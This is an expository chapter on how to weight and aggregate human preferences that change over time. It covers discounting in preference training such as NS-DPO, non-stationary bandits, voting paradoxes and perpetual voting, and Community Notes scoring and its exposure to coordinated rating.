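Suppose a platform asks 100 people an hour a yes-or-no question on which opinion is roughly evenly split. One hour's result has a standard error of 5 percentage points, or a variance of 25. Averaging over w hours reduces the variance to 25/w. But the answers in that average are w/2 hours old on average, so if opinion is moving steadily by d points an hour, the result lags by dw/2 points. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

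expected squared error = 25/w + d²w²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when w³ = 50/d². If opinion drifts by 0.1 points an hour, w³ is 5,000 and the best window is about 17 hours. If it drifts by 1 point an hour, w³ is 50 and the best window is about 4 hours. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in points:

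| Window | Random error alone | Total error, drift of 0.1 an hour | Total error, drift of 1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 hours | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 17 hours | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| 48 hours | 0.7 | 2.5 | 24.0 |

A developer who doesn't know how fast opinion is moving should favour the 4-hour window over the 17-hour one. The shorter window adds one point of error when opinion is moving slowly, but the longer one adds more than five when opinion is moving fast.

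Collecting data for longer doesn't reduce the error once the history exceeds the best window, because opinions keep changing. Hiring more annotators helps, but halving the smallest achievable error takes eight times as many answers an hour.

The best window depends on the kind of drift as well as its speed. If opinion moves about a point each hour but in a random direction, many of the moves cancel out, and the best window is about 9 hours instead of 4.

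### Windows, discounts and restarts

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes three main ways to forget old answers. A sliding window keeps only the answers from the last w hours. Exponential discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each hour of its age. A restart discards the whole history, either on a schedule or when something seems to have changed.

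With γ = 0.95 per hour, an answer's weight halves every 13.5 hours. If answers arrive in hourly batches, discounting with γ = (w − 1)/(w + 1) gives the same random error and average age as a window of w hours. A 17-hour window corresponds to γ = 0.89 and a 4-hour window to γ = 0.6.

If opinion jumps and then stays constant, the discounted average with γ = 0.89 moves 38% of the way to the new level in four hours, while the 17-hour window moves 24%. After 17 hours the window has reached the new level, but the discounted average has moved only 86% of the way. Wang and colleagues note that gradual weighting often works better in practice when change is gradual.

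Scheduled restarts waste data. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that they often happen when nothing has changed, and proposes restarting only when the expected gain from relearning is greater than that from carrying on.

A platform can also test for a change by comparing recent answers with the earlier level. With 100 answers an hour and a threshold of three standard errors, the test would typically take two or three hours to detect a 10-point jump, 9 hours for a 5-point jump and 56 hours for a 2-point jump. The test therefore works well for shocks like the bank failure but badly for slow drift.

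Theoretical guarantees can be a poor guide to choosing a detector. The MASTER algorithm has the best known guarantee for many problems of this kind and works without advance knowledge of how much will change. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that its tests for change can't be triggered in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which would take about 1,400 years at 100 answers an hour. In the paper's simulations, methods built on standard change-detection statistics consistently did better than MASTER.

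Fixed windows have a theoretical weakness too. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for one standard window-based algorithm, no window length achieves the best possible rate of learning, even if preferences change at most once. A window short enough to drop misleading answers soon after a change also keeps discarding useful ones.

### Non-stationary DPO

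Son and colleagues applied exponential discounting to language models. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, starts from a dated version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's score depends on when people judge it:

P(A chosen over B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A at t − score of B at t)))

The method tries to estimate the scores at the present time, T. It takes the ordinary DPO loss for each comparison and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the comparison's date, t:

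weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

The most recent comparisons have a weight of 1, those one step older have a weight of γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The discount also reduces the extra influence that DPO gives to outdated comparisons.

In the savings example, ordinary DPO would estimate support for the reassuring answer at 50%, midway between the morning's 80% and the evening's 20%. If the evening judgements came ten hours after the morning ones, γ = 0.95 would give the morning judgements a weight of 0.60 and lower the estimate to 42%. With γ = 0.7, their weight would be 0.03 and the estimate 22%.

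Discounting answers by age doesn't correct for how many come from each hour. If 900 of the day's 1,000 comparisons came from the morning, with opinions unchanged, γ = 0.95 would give an estimate of 71%. Even γ = 0.7 would give 32%. To weight each hour by its age alone, a developer also has to divide each answer's weight by the number of answers from that hour.

### How much change the theory allows

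Son and colleagues don't assume that preferences change in any particular pattern. They assume a limit on the total change, called a variation budget:

sum of the sizes of all changes in the model's ideal parameters, from one step to the next ≤ B

In the savings example, the score difference between the two answers goes from about +1.4 to −1.4. This uses 2.8 units of the budget whether it happens in one hour or over a whole day. If opinion then returned to where it began, the total would be 5.6.

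Their theorem concerns regret, which here means how much worse the trained model's answers are than the ideal model's, by present preferences. With n comparisons and d features describing each answer, the regret is at most proportional to:

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound for drifting preferences shrinks as n^(−1/4), while standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data when preferences drift, compared with four times as much when they are fixed.

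The comparison is even less favourable if opinion never settles. The bound shrinks with more data only if the total change B grows more slowly than the square root of n. If opinion moves at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement from more data. This fits the simple example above, where a longer history stopped helping once it exceeded the best window.

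The theorem also requires a particular discount factor, 1 − √(B/(dT)), so a developer would have to know B beforehand. In one of Son and colleagues' simulations, with eight features and 100 time steps, the ideal parameters traced a path about 3.1 units long, for which the formula would give γ = 0.94. But the exact value mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97.

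### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, on three kinds of data, with 100 time steps in each dataset. They measured how often the model's ranking of two answers matched the latest preferences.

The first test used survey answers from different countries. The preferences were those of respondents in the United States for the first third of the record, shifted gradually over the middle third to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and then stayed there. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference.

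In the second, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and a different one labelled those after it. The researchers varied when the change happened and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed. The gap between NS-DPO and the ordinary methods reached 20 points when the change came late and nearly every preference reversed. When 70% or fewer of the preferences reversed, the methods performed about equally well.

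The third dataset switched from a reward for helpfulness to one for safety. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points when the switch was gradual, and also beat it when the switch was sudden. But for the sudden switches, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. The γ they calculated reduced the weight of comparisons from before the change to about 1% or less.

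None of these experiments involved people changing their minds. The survey data came from real people, but the simulation treated Germans' answers as Americans' answers at a later date. The experiments show that discounting old labels helps when they contradict the new ones on most questions and the new ones are the target. They don't show how often real preference data meet those conditions.

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) tried a range of exponential discounts on old ratings. Netflix had released more than 100 million dated ratings made by about half a million customers over six years, and the task was to predict each customer's later ratings from their earlier ones. Predictions improved as the discount became milder and were best with no discount.

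Customers' tastes changed over those years, but many of their old preferences persisted, and old ratings also revealed which films appealed to the same people. Discounting old ratings removed some error but lost information that mattered more. The same could easily happen with chatbot preferences. A discount that cuts the effective amount of data by 80% more than doubles the random error on every question, but removes outdated opinions only on questions where people changed their minds.

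The Netflix result might not apply to collective preferences, because each customer had rated few films, while a platform with thousands of answers an hour can discard more and still have enough. It is still the best evidence here about real drift, and a good reason for developers to compare any discount with γ = 1 on later answers from their own annotators.

### Regret when the best answer keeps changing

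NS-DPO learns from a fixed dataset. A system that learns while people use it also chooses which answers to show them, which determines the comparisons it can learn from. Computer scientists study this as a dueling bandit problem. In each round, the learner picks two options, a person says which they prefer, and the learner gets no information about the others.

The usual measure of success compares the learner with the best single option over the whole period. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a two-option example of why this fails when preferences change. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to B for 500 rounds, and then 80% prefer B for another 500. A system that always offers A does as well as any other that sticks to one answer, so its regret by this measure is zero.

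Dynamic regret compares the learner with whichever option is best in each round. The learner picks two options per round, and its loss is the best option's average chance of beating them, minus one half. In the example, always offering A gives a loss of 0.3 in each of the last 500 rounds, so the dynamic regret is 150.

If preferences could reverse every round, no learner could keep dynamic regret low, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove two bounds on dynamic regret for K options and T rounds. If preferences switch about S times, regret grows at most in proportion to √(SKT), apart from logarithmic terms. For gradual change, the bound is V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any pairwise preference. They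 also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

Their algorithm runs two copies of a learner against each other. Each copy picks an option with a probability that depends on the option's weight, and an option's weight increases when it wins. After every round the algorithm also gives each option a small share of the total weight. Without this share, an option that had lost for weeks would have so little weight that it could hardly recover when opinion turned in its favour.

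The first bound requires knowing S in advance. If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta's bound becomes S√(KT). With two options, 10,000 rounds and four switches, this raises the bound from 283 to 566, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm doesn't need to know S. It counts only changes of winner, the option that would beat every other in a majority of comparisons, so a shift in opinion between two unpopular answers doesn't count. The algorithm eliminates options that have lost too heavily, retests them from time to time, and restarts when none are left.

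They also define a stricter count that includes only significant changes. Roughly, a change is significant once every option has, over some stretch of rounds, lost at least √(K × number of rounds in the stretch) relative to the best one, where K is the number of options. With two options and 100 comparisons an hour, a reversal to 55–45 has to last about eight hours to count, and one to 80–20 has to last 13 minutes. Under some extra assumptions about how preferences fit together, their guarantee depends only on this smaller count.

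The stricter count leaves out small, brief reversals, but it would include a sharp reaction to news, even one that was over by the next day. Dynamic regret is defined against an ideal system that follows preferences both when they shift in such a reaction and when they return.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting makes a system forget everything at the same rate, but someone who used to like short answers and now wants detail probably still cares as much about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to keep what is still valid. The system chooses one of several chatbot answers for a user and receives a rating only for that answer. It tracks its certainty about each combination of user and answer characteristics. In standard methods this certainty can only grow, but PEARL lowers it for a combination when a prediction there is wrong by more than usual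 for that user. It then tries a wider range of answers until its predictions improve.

They tested the system on the ratings in PRISM, scaled from 0 to 1. After training, they reversed the ratings of some users, so that each person's favourite answers became their least favourite. With half of the users reversed, the average ratings of the chosen answers were:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
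| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Update the model, always choose the predicted best | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681, against 0.684 for always choosing the answer predicted to be best. When three quarters of users reversed their ratings, a model that never updated did worse than random choice. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of trying other answers suits both stable and changing preferences, so they adjust the rate based on recent errors.

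The drift was again simulated, and the simulation doesn't match the idea behind the method very well. Reversing all of a person's ratings changes their preferences about everything, including accuracy. A better test would change one preference and leave the rest alone.

Noise is another difficulty for any system that forgets old judgements after a surprising one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a system makes only a limited number of mistakes per change of preference if it updates after its first error following each change. A system that never uses feedback on its actions makes errors in proportion to the time it runs. But the proof assumes unambiguous situations. If a person's preference changes once in 500 answers, and they depart from their usual answer 15% of the time anyway, only about 1% of their surprising answers mark a change.

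The time people take to answer might help identify real changes in their preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response time as a sign of how strong a preference is, in a reward model that adapts to people whose preferences are new to it. People in the first kidney study took longer over their unusual answers, so a quick answer that contradicts earlier ones may be better evidence of a real change than a slow one.

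### When the latest preference is the wrong target

All these methods aim to learn what people prefer now. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. They also recognise that people will use the finished model later, when its training reflects past preferences.

That delay matters a lot after a news event. Suppose a reaction shifts opinion by 10 points and has a half-life of 12 hours, and a developer finishes training at its peak, then keeps the model in use for 30 days. The reaction will average only 0.24 points over those 30 days, so a method that perfectly measured opinion at the end of training would be wrong by nearly 10 points for the average user. The developer would do better to predict opinion over the period of use, and an older average might be a more accurate prediction.

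A system that updates every hour avoids this delay, but its discount factor then determines how much of each reaction it follows. The table assumes the same 10-point reaction and 100 answers an hour:

| γ per hour | Largest effect of the reaction | Hours until that peak | Hours to follow 90% of a lasting change | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.3 points | 5 | 7 | 2.1 points |
| 0.9 | 5.0 points | 12 | 22 | 1.1 points |
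| 0.95 | 3.6 points | 17 | 45 | 0.8 points |
| 0.99 | 1.2 points | 36 | 230 | 0.4 points |

With γ = 0.95, the event affects the average most 17 hours later, when opinion itself has already gone more than halfway back. The system would therefore respond most strongly to the event while its users were calming down.

A single discount factor γ can't both filter out the short reaction and follow a lasting change quickly, because it treats both kinds of change alike. Limiting the reaction's effect to 2 points requires a γ of about 0.98, and the system then needs nearly five days to follow 90% of a lasting change.

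Better statistics can only partly solve this problem, because it takes time to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. Even an analyst who knew the exact size of the shift, and that it would either last or fade with a 12-hour half-life, would need about 15 hours of answers to separate the two possibilities by three standard errors. In reality nobody knows the half-life, and measured reactions to news often fade quickly at first and then slowly, so no single half-life describes them.

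Keswani and colleagues suggest that giving recent choices more weight suits legitimate changes of view, while noise-resistant methods suit random changes. A developer therefore has to determine which kind of change is occurring before choosing a method.

### Separating fast and slow movements

Koren's answer to the failure of discounting was to keep all the data and model the different kinds of change separately. In his model, a customer's average rating on a given day has three parts:

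average on day t = usual level + slow trend + effect of that day alone

The third part captures passing effects, such as a bad mood or another member of the household using the account, so they distort the model's estimate of the customer's lasting taste much less. A prediction for a later day can use only the first two parts.

A collective reading could have a slow level, a reaction to news that fades, and a regular daily pattern. A simple version needs only two averages. Suppose a platform keeps a fast average with γ = 0.7 and a slow one with γ = 0.99, and normally acts on the slow one. When the fast average jumps, the platform waits 48 hours. If the fast average is still at least 5 points from its level before the jump, the platform treats the change as lasting and moves the slow average to match.

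Two days after a temporary 10-point reaction with a 12-hour half-life, the fast average would be within a point of its old level, whereas after a lasting 10-point change it would still be 10 points away. With 100 answers an hour, random error would cause the wrong decision at most about 2% of the time. The temporary reaction would never move the slow average by more than about 1.2 points, and the platform would adopt a lasting change after two days. A single discount factor that followed 90% of a lasting change in two days would let through about three times as much of the temporary reaction.

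To average out the daily pattern, the window should match the length of the cycle. If evening users always prefer more cautious answers than morning users, a 4-hour average will swing every day, but a window of exactly 24 hours cancels the swing. For cycles of unknown length, *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) applies windows of doubling length to the same stream of answers, then picks the shortest one whose top-ranked option has matched that of the longest window throughout a long trial period.

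Using separate components still requires assumptions about how long reactions last. A reaction with a half-life of three days would remain above 6 points after 48 hours, so the two-average rule would wrongly classify it as a lasting change. Continuing news coverage could cause the same error. A platform could set the waiting time by measuring how reactions to earlier events faded.

The waiting time also depends on how much harm a delay would do. A developer can wait a week for the evidence to settle before changing a chatbot's general tone. But after a bank has failed, two days is a long time for the chatbot to keep reassuring depositors, so the developer might reasonably follow the fast average at once and accept that some of the alarm will turn out to be temporary.

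## Combining votes across people and across hours

A platform that combines answers from several people over several hours can get opposite results depending on which it combines first. Suppose it asks the same five people every hour whether a chatbot should give depositors the cautious answer for the next hour:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
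| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Yes wins each of the three hours by 3 to 2, so the chatbot gives the cautious answer throughout. But three of the five people each voted No twice and Yes once.

### When majorities conflict

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with three issues instead of three hours, to illustrate Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority decides each issue but most people disagree with most of the decisions. If the five people voted on all three hours as a package, No throughout would beat Yes throughout by 3 to 2. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes the closely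 related Ostrogorski paradox, in which a majority supports a party even though most people reject its position on most issues.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Choosing Yes every hour matches 9 of the 15 answers and choosing No every hour matches only 6, but two people account for six of the nine Yes matches. If each hour is a separate decision, following the hourly majority gives people what they asked for more often, but if the platform is choosing one policy to keep, the three people who are usually outvoted have a reasonable complaint.

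The paradox can't arise if the average majority is at least three quarters, an older rule that Baharav and colleagues extend. If more than half of the people disagree with most decisions, each of those people agrees with less than half of the decisions. Even if everyone else agrees with every decision, the average majority must then be below three quarters. In the example it is 60%.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about as often as they would if each vote split roughly 84 to 16, so the paradox is unlikely in ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. It is more of a risk on contested questions. It can't arise if every pair of people differs on less than about 41% of the issues, a condition that *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) credits to Laffond and Lainé.

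### Averages when turnout varies

Averaging avoids the conflict as long as everyone answers every hour. Support for Yes is 60% in each hour, so the average over hours is 60%. The first three people said Yes a third of the time and the other two always did, so the average over people is also 60%. Both calculations add up the same 15 answers and divide by 15. The order matters in majority voting because the first step discards the size of each majority before the next step.

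When people skip hours, the averages separate. Suppose the first three people answer only in hour 1, while the other two answer every time:

| What counts equally | Average support for Yes |
|---|---|
| Each hour | 87% |
| Each answer | 78% |
| Each person | 60% |

The last figure matches the result with full turnout only by chance. It would have been 40% if the first three people had each answered once, in an hour when they said No.

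Reweighting the answers can't always give people equal weight and hours equal weight at the same time. In this example, weighting the five people equally would give the first three 60% of the total. But those three answered only in hour 1, which would get just a third of the total if the three hours were weighted equally. The platform has to choose which to weight equally, estimate the missing answers with a model, or persuade people to answer more regularly. It makes sense to weight people equally when deciding on a lasting policy, and hours equally when recording how opinion changed during the day.

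### What a reward model does with the hour

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, even when developers pool comparisons without recording who made them or when. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. One of their examples is the day of the week.

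An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that people choose it over each alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

If the hidden context is the hour, each hour's weight in that probability is its share of the comparisons, so busy hours can determine which answer comes first. Suppose everyone in the morning ranks the three savings answers as A (reassuring), B (cautious), C (see an adviser), and everyone in the evening ranks them B, C, A. The share of comparisons that each answer wins against the other two is then:

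| Answer | 60% of comparisons from the morning | 70% from the morning |
|---|---|---|
| A, reassuring | 60% | **70%** |
| B, cautious | **70%** | 65% |
| C, see an adviser | 20% | 15% |

The best answer changes from B to A once more than two thirds of the comparisons come from the morning, even though each person's opinions are the same in every column. In the first column, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. It still comes second because B beats C unanimously, but it would come first if C were removed.

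Frequent raters gain influence in the same way. An annotator who makes 500 comparisons counts for as much as 100 annotators who make five each. A developer who has the dates and identifiers can reweight the data, though the conflict between weighting hours equally and weighting people equally remains. Reweighting also doesn't remove the effect of C, which comes from the Borda count itself.

Pooled comparisons also don't measure how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The grants matter a great deal to a minority, but the reward model learns to favor answers that omit them. Stakes can also vary by hour, since a few hours after a bank failure may matter more to depositors than weeks of ordinary ones. The researchers prove that with hidden context, no method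 can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They do offer a way to detect the problem. Their reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. If a developer saw a similar drop after pooling several days of comparisons, they would have reason to check whether the date matters, though the drop wouldn't identify the date as the cause.

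### Rules that take past decisions into account

If the same people vote every hour and the majority always wins, the same 40% minority can lose every time. Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting in 2020 to deal with such cases. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) defines a perpetual voting rule as one that picks each winner from the current votes and all earlier votes and outcomes.

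Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, study how simple such rules can be while still treating people fairly. One simple kind gives each person a weight that depends on how often they have won, and chooses the option whose supporters have the greatest total weight. For example, the rule could set:

weight = 1 / (1 + number of past decisions the person approved of)

This rule satisfies simple proportionality, which *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) defines for people who never change their minds and each approve of exactly one option. Every option must win in proportion to its number of supporters, so with n people, an option with k supporters wins exactly k of the first n decisions.

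This holds because once an option with k supporters has won k times, each supporter's weight is 1/(k + 1), so their total weight is below 1. Until all n decisions have been made, some other option has won fewer times than it has supporters, so its supporters' total weight is at least 1. The first option therefore can't win again until every other option has won as many times as it has supporters. If three people always want Yes and two always want No, Yes wins three of the first five decisions and No wins two.

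Another guarantee limits dry spells, which are runs of consecutive decisions that a person loses. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Lackner looked for rules under which everyone approves of at least one decision in every interval of some fixed length. In the example with groups of three and two people, the minority never loses more than two decisions in a row.

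These rules don't necessarily remove Anscombe's paradox. For the five people in the table, the weighting rule still chooses Yes every hour, by total weights of 3 to 2, 2 to 1.5, and about 1.7 to 1. Each of the first three people wins once but still loses most of the time.

Taking turns is also a poor way to settle questions of fact, such as whether deposits are safe, because the answer doesn't depend on whose turn it is. It works for the tone of a shared assistant, where the 40% of people who prefer one style can reasonably expect it 40% of the time.

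Turnout also causes a problem for the weighting rule. A regular participant who has approved of nine past decisions has a weight of 0.1, while a newcomer has a weight of 1. Anyone could regain full weight by opening a new account. Starting newcomers at the average weight would reduce this incentive, but people who had won more often than average would still gain by opening a new account.

### Several winners, and preferences that react to decisions

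Some votes choose a set of winners. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023), in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting*, use the example of a council that replaces a third of its members each year. A voter whose candidates all lose this year may still be well represented by members elected earlier, and a group too small for a permanent seat could have one every few years. A platform that shows several answers at once could likewise represent different people with different answers on the screen and with the answers it shows at different hours.

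Elkind and colleagues classify such problems partly by how preferences change. Preferences may stay fixed, vary for outside reasons (someone wants a meat-free restaurant on Fridays), or react to earlier decisions (someone won't eat at the same restaurant twice in a row). Elkind and colleagues also distinguish fairness over the whole sequence, fairness over set intervals, and limits on how long anyone has to wait for a good outcome. A system can be fair over the whole sequence while letting some people lose for months, so an hourly system also needs a limit on waiting.

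David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia proposed a model for preferences that change in response to decisions. The model's state is the list of everyone's current preferences. The group chooses an option, and that choice determines how likely each possible next list is. A policy specifies which option to choose for each possible list.

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, use this model to dispute Parkes and Procaccia's suggestion that a group should not choose an option if everyone currently prefers the same alternative. They argue that following this principle may leave everyone worse off later.

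Suppose each person in a group of friends would get 10 points of enjoyment from eating at restaurant X tonight and 8 from restaurant Y. Tomorrow only X will be open, and each of them will get 10 points from eating there if they didn't eat there tonight, but only 4 if they did. Choosing X tonight gives each of them 14 points over the two days, while choosing Y gives them 18. Their unanimous preference for X is a poor guide if it covers only tonight's meal.

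The argument depends on knowing how choices affect later preferences. Kulkarni and Neth assume that the planner knows the probabilities, that people's benefits can be added together, and that one discount factor for future benefits applies to the whole group. The last assumption avoids the inconsistency that Jackson and Yariv proved for groups whose members differ in patience. Few platforms know any of these things well enough to overrule a unanimous public. The planner could also tell the friends about tomorrow and let them choose for both days at once.

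### Supermajorities, waiting periods and separate thresholds

Designers can also make a collective decision harder to change, so that noise and brief reactions have less effect. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, for example 60% or two thirds of the votes. Suppose a platform polls 100 randomly chosen people every hour, and the public is evenly divided. The chance that at least 60 of them say Yes is 2.8% in any given hour, but about 50% at least once over a day. If the threshold were 67, the Yes votes would reach it by chance about four times a year.

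With a waiting period, the platform acts only if support lasts. If it requires at least 60 people to say Yes in three consecutive hours, an evenly divided public triggers a change about once every five years. If true support is 65%, the change takes about four hours on average. The rule filters out noise because random errors rarely repeat, and it adds little delay when support is real.

It does much less against reactions to news. If an event raises support from 50% to 70%, and the effect has a half-life of 12 hours, support stays above 60% for 12 hours. A three-hour wait wouldn't stop the change. The waiting period has to be longer than the time the reaction would stay above the threshold:

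time above threshold = half-life × log₂(size of the jump / distance from the old level to the threshold)

Separate thresholds for adopting and repealing make a decision switch back and forth less often. With one threshold at 50%, an evenly divided public would reverse the decision about every two hours. If adoption requires at least 60 Yes votes and repeal requires 40 or fewer, each decision lasts about 35 hours on average. With 41 to 59 Yes votes, the existing policy stays in place.

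### Conviction voting

In conviction voting, support accumulates while people maintain it and fades after they withdraw it. The platform keeps a running total for each proposal and adopts the proposal when the total passes a threshold. With a retention of 0.9, the total each hour is:

new total = 0.9 × old total + number of current supporters

If 100 people support a proposal for three hours, the total goes from 100 to 190 to 271. A steady group of 30 needs about 22 hours to reach 271. A group of 27 would never reach it, because a steady group's total can't exceed ten times its size. Exponential discounting of training data uses the same arithmetic, but here a platform applies it directly to a decision.

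The retention rate sets how much persistence counts compared with numbers:

| Retention per hour | Total for 100 people after 3 hours | Highest possible total for 30 steady supporters | Time the 30 need to match the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 219 | 100 | Never |
| 0.9 | 271 | 300 | About 22 hours |
| 0.99 | 297 | 3,000 | About 10 hours |

A large crowd can win in an afternoon even with low retention, but a small group can win only if retention is high and the group waits. In both cases, the total counts only supporters, so it doesn't reflect what the rest of the public thinks. Thirty people could eventually adopt a proposal that 70 oppose, unless the platform also counts opponents and compares the two totals.

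A platform must also decide how long each vote lasts. If people have to vote again every hour, the result favours those with free time. If each vote stays in place until its owner withdraws it, votes from people who have forgotten about the proposal still count.

### How Community Notes fixes a result

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), combines several of these devices. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints agree that it is helpful. The core of its scoring system predicts each rating as:

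overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers viewpoints from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their support and the note's helpfulness score stays low. To appear, a note must normally score at least 0.40 for helpfulness and between −0.5 and 0.5 for viewpoint, and pass further checks.

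*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes X's timing rules as of November 2026. X recalculates scores every hour. When a note qualifies, X waits 30 to 60 minutes before displaying it. The note can then lose or regain its status until two weeks after its creation, when X locks the status permanently. The lock dates from January 2023, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025).

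The score contains a further delay, because the system pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte shows that this works roughly as if every note began with nine neutral ratings:

helpfulness score = average support × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

Average support here means what remains of the ratings after subtracting leniency and shared viewpoint. A note with average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Requiring more ratings protects the system from a few enthusiastic early raters. But Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that would have reached 0.40 if more ratings of the same kind had arrived. Of those old enough to study fully, 44% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day, so requiring more evidence amounted to rejecting them.

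A helpful rating can even lower a note's score. A note with 20 ratings and average support of 0.58 has a score of 0.40. If another person rates it helpful, but only 0.2 above the model's prediction for that person, the score falls to 0.39.

Many notes disappear between display and the lock. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their status. Displaying a note increased its number of ratings by 39% on average, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. It also made people who usually agreed with the note's writer more supportive, and people who usually disagreed more negative.

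Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings from people who usually disagreed with the note's writer. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, so the excluded ratings had helped to remove them. Leaving out a note's most likely critics would improve most notes' scores, so this result doesn't show that the ratings were unfair. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish coordinated attacks from ordinary disagreement.

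Disappearances may also affect fewer readers than the 30% suggests. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) tracked 6,757 posts for 48 hours after a note first appeared. Note status changed again on about a fifth of them, but 93% of the views in those 48 hours came while a note was showing.

### Coordinated bursts and strategic timing

Some attacks are certainly coordinated. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after somebody proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged its subscribers to rate notes.

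A burst of votes is hard to judge from timing alone, because a real event also brings many people with the same opinion at the same moment. How they came to vote matters more. If an open poll normally gets 100 votes an hour and an organiser sends 1,000 followers to it within an hour, they will cast 91% of that hour's votes. If the platform instead polls 100 people chosen at random from 100,000 users, those followers will cast about one vote. Community Notes already shows some notes to randomly chosen raters, and Laprevotte used their ratings to check the quality of published notes.

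Protecting against one kind of attack can make another easier. Laprevotte proposes to publish a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has published before. The note must also still pass if it receives one additional strongly negative rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, adding this rule to X's system would have increased publications by 39%. With the rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under the present system. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on whether hiding a good note does more harm than displaying a bad one.

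Attackers can also exploit a known deadline by voting just before it. In conviction voting with a retention of 0.9, 100 people who vote for the three hours before a decision add 271 points. The same votes cast a day earlier would add only about 22. If the platform picks the deciding hour at random from a 24-hour period, a burst just before the period begins adds 104 points on average. Community Notes' two-week lock has the same weakness in principle, because a campaign just before the lock leaves others no time to respond.

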